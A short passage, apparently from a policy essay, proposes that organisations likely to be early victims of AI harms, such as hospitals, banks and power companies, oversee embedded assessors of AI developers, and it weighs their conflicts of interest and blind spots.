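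One way to reduce the first two problems would be to give a formal role to likely early victims, such as software hosts, hospitals, banks and power companies. They have technical staff, and each has enough at stake to make monitoring worthwhile. They may also notice a problem first, as Hugging Face did in July. A board of such organisations could help to choose embedded assessors, read their unredacted reports and dismiss those who missed obvious problems.

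These organisations would be AI's closest equivalent to the farmer downstream, but many buy AI products from developers or sell them services, and might not want to offend them. They would also pay most attention to harms that reach them first, such as break-ins and outages. A bank, for example, has no more reason than anyone else to look for early signs of a catastrophe that would affect everybody.
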